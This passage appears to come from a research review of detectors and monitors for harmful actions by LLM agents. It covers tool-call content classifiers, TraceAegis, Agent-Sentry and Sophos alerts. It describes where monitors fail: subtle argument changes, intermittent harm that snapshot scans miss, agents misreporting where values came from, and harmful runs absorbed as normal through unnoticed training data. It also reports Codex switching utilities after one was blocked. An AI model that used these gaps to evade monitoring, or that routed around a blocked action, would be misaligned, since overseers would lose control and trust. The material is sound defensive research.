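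Only the methods based on the size and timing of writes separated harmful updates from honest ones reasonably well. With a separate baseline for each kind of work, they detected 87% of the attacks they apply to and flagged 22% of the clean runs with updates. Separating the baselines reduced the false alarms only from ten to seven. The decision tree detected 65% of the attacks and flagged 9% of the clean runs. Neither approach applies to deletions or changes of permissions, so their detection rates over all 55 attacks are 36% and 27%.

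The sample is also small. The 60 clean test runs consist of three runs of each of 20 scenarios. The decision tree's overall false alarm rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of 0% to 13%.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether provenance can distinguish harmful writes from honest ones, using 21 attack runs and 21 clean runs of the same tasks. The records identified the changed file and the agent's process in all 42 runs. For tasks where the malicious input came from a file, the researchers could trace a path from reading a file to writing the memory in 12 of 13 attack runs and in all 13 clean runs. A provenance graph can help an investigator find out who changed what, but it can look the same for an attack and an honest update.

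More telemetry of this kind would not solve the problem. If a harmful write and a legitimate one have the same recorded details, including the account and the file, a detector that uses only those details must give both the same score. Chen and colleagues suggest changing the system, for example by making the agent request updates through a separate trusted program, so that any write that bypassed the program would be suspicious in itself.

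### Contents of tool calls

Tool calls contain information that file events leave out. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much that information helps detect attacks. The study used agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Its main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 4,402 runs on 80 tasks. In 3,797 of the runs, an attacker had altered what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both.

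Zavrak compared two descriptions of each tool call, one based on metadata and the other on content. The metadata consisted of the tool's name, a numerical code computed from the arguments, and the length of the reply. For the content, a small language model converted the arguments and the reply into 384 numbers each, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. A classifier then gave each run a single score.

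A monitor that used only metadata had an AUROC of about 0.64, which varied by about 0.11 across three repetitions, so it was only modestly better than chance. Every neural network that used content reached at least 0.89. The attacks mostly changed the content of the tool calls, not the choice of tools, so the metadata contained little evidence of them.

Using the links between calls improved scores very little. The best network that used them scored 0.917, compared with 0.896 for one that did not. XGBoost, the tree-based classifier from the experiments on missing labels, also did not use them and scored highest, at 0.975.

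These figures come from tests on tasks that did not appear in training. When Zavrak instead divided the runs at random, so that training and test runs shared tasks, one network's AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 with metadata and from 0.891 to 0.992 with content. The random split made a nearly useless metadata monitor look good because the monitor could recognise tasks by their tools. A classifier can take the same shortcut with inherited labels, but here the shortcut raised the AUROC even though the labels were correct.

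Splitting by task does not remove every shortcut. All the attacked runs in RAS-Eval came from one language model, GLM-4-Flash, while the benign runs came from eight. Zavrak checked that metadata could not identify GLM-4-Flash, but points out that its writing style might still show in the content. Some of the advantage of using content could therefore come from recognising the model. On a second dataset, ATBench, which has shorter runs and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.784, even though Zavrak split those runs without regard to task.

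The results also varied with the kind of attack. In one repetition, a content-based monitor caught 87% of the attacks that changed both arguments and replies, but 37% (21 of 57) of those that changed only the arguments. Replacing one file name with another barely changes the meaning of a call. An agent that sends the right file to the wrong address makes a similarly small change, and a monitor that averages over the whole text may miss it.

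### Learning which paths are permitted

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns from normal runs which tools may follow which others. One of its two test agents takes a patient's symptoms, chooses the right hospital departments and fetches a checklist from each. TraceAegis assigns each tool to a level according to when the agent calls it. Tools that the agent calls in either order, such as those of two departments, share a level. TraceAegis then cuts every run into short paths through the levels.

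This step greatly reduces the number of examples needed. With 18 departments, visits to two of them can follow 18 × 17 = 306 different sequences, but involve only 18 short paths. Removing the levels lowered TraceAegis's F1 on this agent from 0.948 to 0.499 with one language model and from 0.965 to 0.756 with another.

A language model next summarises the conditions under which each path is normal, for example that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics. When a new run arrives, TraceAegis first checks whether its paths have occurred before and then whether their conditions hold. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails the second check, even though its order of calls has occurred before.

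Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal runs each for the hospital agent and a purchasing agent. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis detected 96% of the hospital agent's abnormal runs and 93% of the purchasing agent's. The false alarm rates, calculated from the published precision and accuracy, were about 3% and 7%. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, they were 36% and 22%, so the method's performance depends heavily on the model that writes and applies the conditions.

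Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent in use at a technology company, where it detected 132 of 140 deliberate disturbances of the agent's normal path. They report this 94.3% detection rate as accuracy and give no false alarm rate for the company's ordinary runs. The agent followed five fixed stages, which suits a method based on order, whereas a general coding agent has no such sequence to learn.

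Agent-Sentry checks where the values in a tool call came from. When an agent is about to pay a bill, for example, the account number may come from the user's request, a trusted contact list or a web page that anyone could have edited. Sequeira and Iqbal turn this information into 17 features, such as the share of arguments from untrusted sources, and train an XGBoost classifier to label each action as allowed, blocked or ambiguous. For ambiguous actions, a second check compares sensitive values with those in earlier benign runs. A language model decides the remaining cases using the user's request and short excerpts from the untrusted sources.

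Sequeira and Iqbal also built a version that replaces XGBoost with combinations of 11 hand-written checks. They tested both versions on 5,380 runs that they had generated, and on 670 runs of hand-written tasks from two existing benchmarks:

| Training and test data | XGBoost: benign runs allowed; attacks blocked | Written checks: benign runs allowed; attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Different parts of the generated runs | 96.4%; 96.8% | 89.3%; 95.3% |
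| Trained on generated runs, tested on hand-written tasks | 64.4%; 90.9% | 79.1%; 95.0% |
| Different parts of the runs on hand-written tasks | 69.1%; 91.2% | 87.1%; 93.2% |
| The same runs on hand-written tasks for both | not tested | 95.1%; 94.3% |

The figures in the paper's abstract come from the last row, where the checks had already been exposed to the test runs. The second row better indicates how the checks would perform in a new deployment. There, XGBoost stopped more than a third of the benign runs, ten times the rate on the generated runs. Sequeira and Iqbal explain that the hand-written tasks often leave important details to a file or web page, as in "read this file and pay the bill", so benign actions resemble injected ones. The tasks also use tool sequences absent from the training data.

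XGBoost needs more data than the written checks. The generated benchmark had 237 to 681 benign runs per agent, while the hand-written tasks supplied at most a few dozen. Trained on 11 benign runs of a shopping agent and a small amount of the generated data, XGBoost allowed 36% of that agent's benign runs, while the written checks allowed 73%.

The language model by itself allowed 98.0% of the benign generated runs and blocked 95.4% of the attacks, about the same as the full system. The earlier stages mainly made the system faster, because they left only 3.1% of the decisions to the model. The model's results also depended on a carefully tuned prompt, and fell to 82.0% and 75.5% with an untuned one.

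Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent to report where each value came from. It checks some of these reports against the source text, but Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that an attacker could still influence the reports. A misbehaving agent could presumably also misreport its sources.

### Ordinary work that resembles an attack

False alarms also occur outside experiments. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes alerts that coding agents triggered on customers' Windows computers over seven days in June 2026. Sophos sells the detector, and the figures are its own. Counted by affected machine, 56.2% of the alerts that blocked an action were for accessing credentials, and 28.8% were for running programs. Among alerts that only recorded an event, the largest groups were for evading defences (38.5%) and communicating with outside servers (34.0%).

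In one case, a browser tool used by Claude Code decrypted saved browser data. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but thinks the rule was right to block it. In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site. When the detector blocked one Windows utility, Codex switched to another. Sophos had regarded such switching as a sign of a human intruder, because a simple malicious script would fail.

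These percentages describe the mix of alerts, not how often agents cause them. Sophos gives no counts of alerts, agents or computers, so readers cannot calculate a false alarm rate. Sophos also could not settle every case. For example, Cursor, another coding agent, tried to add a script to the programs that start with Windows, and Sophos could not tell what the script was for.

A developer who used such alerts as training labels would therefore label much harmless activity as harmful. Exempting everything that a known agent starts would stop the false alarms, but the rule would then also miss an agent that really was stealing credentials. Sophos proposes adjusting some rules for known agents and leaving others unchanged, since some actions are risky whoever performs them.

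Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, measured how closely agents resemble ordinary software. They wanted to find agents that employees run without their company's approval, so their detector looks for agents whether or not they cause harm. They ran each of 12 simulated agents and nine benign workloads five times on one workstation. Three of the benign workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same script as an agent but contacted an ordinary web service instead of a language model.

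Canale and Soulis tested two rules based only on behaviour. The first flags a script interpreter, such as Python, if it has an encrypted web connection and has started a command shell. The second applies the same test to any program. The first rule caught nine of the 12 agents and the second caught ten. Both flagged all three twins and the installation of a software package with npm, a common developer tool. They did not flag the other five benign workloads, which included downloading code and building programs.

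Canale and Soulis's own detector also checks which service a program contacts. It flagged no benign workload and found every agent in most of the five repetitions. They had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same workloads, so this was not an independent test. The bench is also too small to rank detectors, as they say.

Checking which service an agent contacts solves their problem but not the problem of monitoring for harm, because an approved agent contacts the same language model whether it is doing its job or misbehaving. Its honest and harmful runs can therefore look alike in both identity and behaviour, and only the content or context of its actions may distinguish them.

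One simulated agent called its model every ten seconds, closed the connection five seconds later and started a short-lived shell for each call. About one scan in three detected it. In normal use, the detector scans once an hour, so a six-second theft at a random moment would coincide with a scan about once in 600 times. A monitor for brief harm therefore has to record events continuously instead of taking snapshots.

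### Laboratory data and clean labels

Malware research shows that tests on staged data can overstate how well a detector works in real use. Detectors that judge a program by its behaviour usually learn from sandbox traces, which are recordings of programs that researchers run on an isolated machine. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya and colleagues (2025) compared these with traces from real users' computers. Performance was over 90% when measured in the usual way, on sandbox traces. On real computers, it was about 20% for detectors trained on sandbox traces and about 50% for detectors trained on traces from real computers.

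Kaya and colleagues attribute the gap to wrong labels, differences between the two settings, and features that happen to predict the label in one dataset but have no real connection to malware. Training on real data helped their detectors, but the results still fell far short of those in the laboratory. Pevný and Somol's simpler networks had a similar weakness and did much worse on web traffic a month newer than their training data.

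An agent benchmark is also a kind of sandbox, because researchers choose the tasks, the tools and usually the harm. Agent-Sentry's false alarms rose tenfold between two benchmarks that were both artificial, and the move to real work could be a larger change. The experiments on agents also had much cleaner labels than a developer would have, and much more harm:

| Study | Share of runs with harm | Where the labels came from |
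|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 48% of test runs | Researchers judged each attack run, and the training runs were clean |
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | 86% of all runs | The dataset recorded which runs were under attack |
| Liu and colleagues | about 50% of test runs | Researchers generated normal and abnormal runs separately |
| Sequeira and Iqbal, generated runs | 39% of all runs | A comparison of each action with the known aim of the attack |

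Chen and colleagues came closest to testing intermittent harm, with a single malicious event in each otherwise normal attack run. Sequeira and Iqbal also labelled the honest actions in an attacked run as benign, so their classifier did not learn from labels inherited from the whole run. Zavrak's monitor had only one label per run, but that label was correct. None of the four studies tested what happens when harmful runs are mixed in with the clean ones. Sophos's alerts come from real work, but they lack verified labels and so cannot be used to measure accuracy. Canale and Soulis tested an intermittent agent, but it did no harm and they knew exactly when it was running.

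Unnoticed harm in the training data would probably affect these methods differently. STIDE accepts any sequence it has stored, so one bad run is enough to make that run's sequences count as normal. TraceAegis has the same weakness, because Liu and colleagues designed it so that new data can add permitted orderings but never remove them. In the worked example, if reviewers miss 40 of the 100 bad runs, either method would have 40 chances to learn a harmful pattern. Requiring a pattern to appear in several runs before it counts as normal would, like trimming, help only against one-off harm.

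Agent-Sentry's written checks look more robust to labeling errors. A combination of checks counts as a sign of an attack only if it occurred in harmful actions and never in benign ones. If one harmful action is mislabeled as benign, the combination becomes ambiguous, and the later stages still examine the action. The combination would count as a sign of honest work only if every harmful action that produced it were mislabeled, which could happen if reviewers never notice the harm.

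Researchers could use Chen and colleagues' recordings to test directly how attacks in the training data affect the detectors. Adding two attack runs to the 176 clean training runs would make attacks 1.1% of the training set. Researchers could then retrain the detectors and count how many similar attacks each one misses. Comparing the results for two copies of the same attack with those for two unrelated attacks would separate the effect of repetition from that of quantity.
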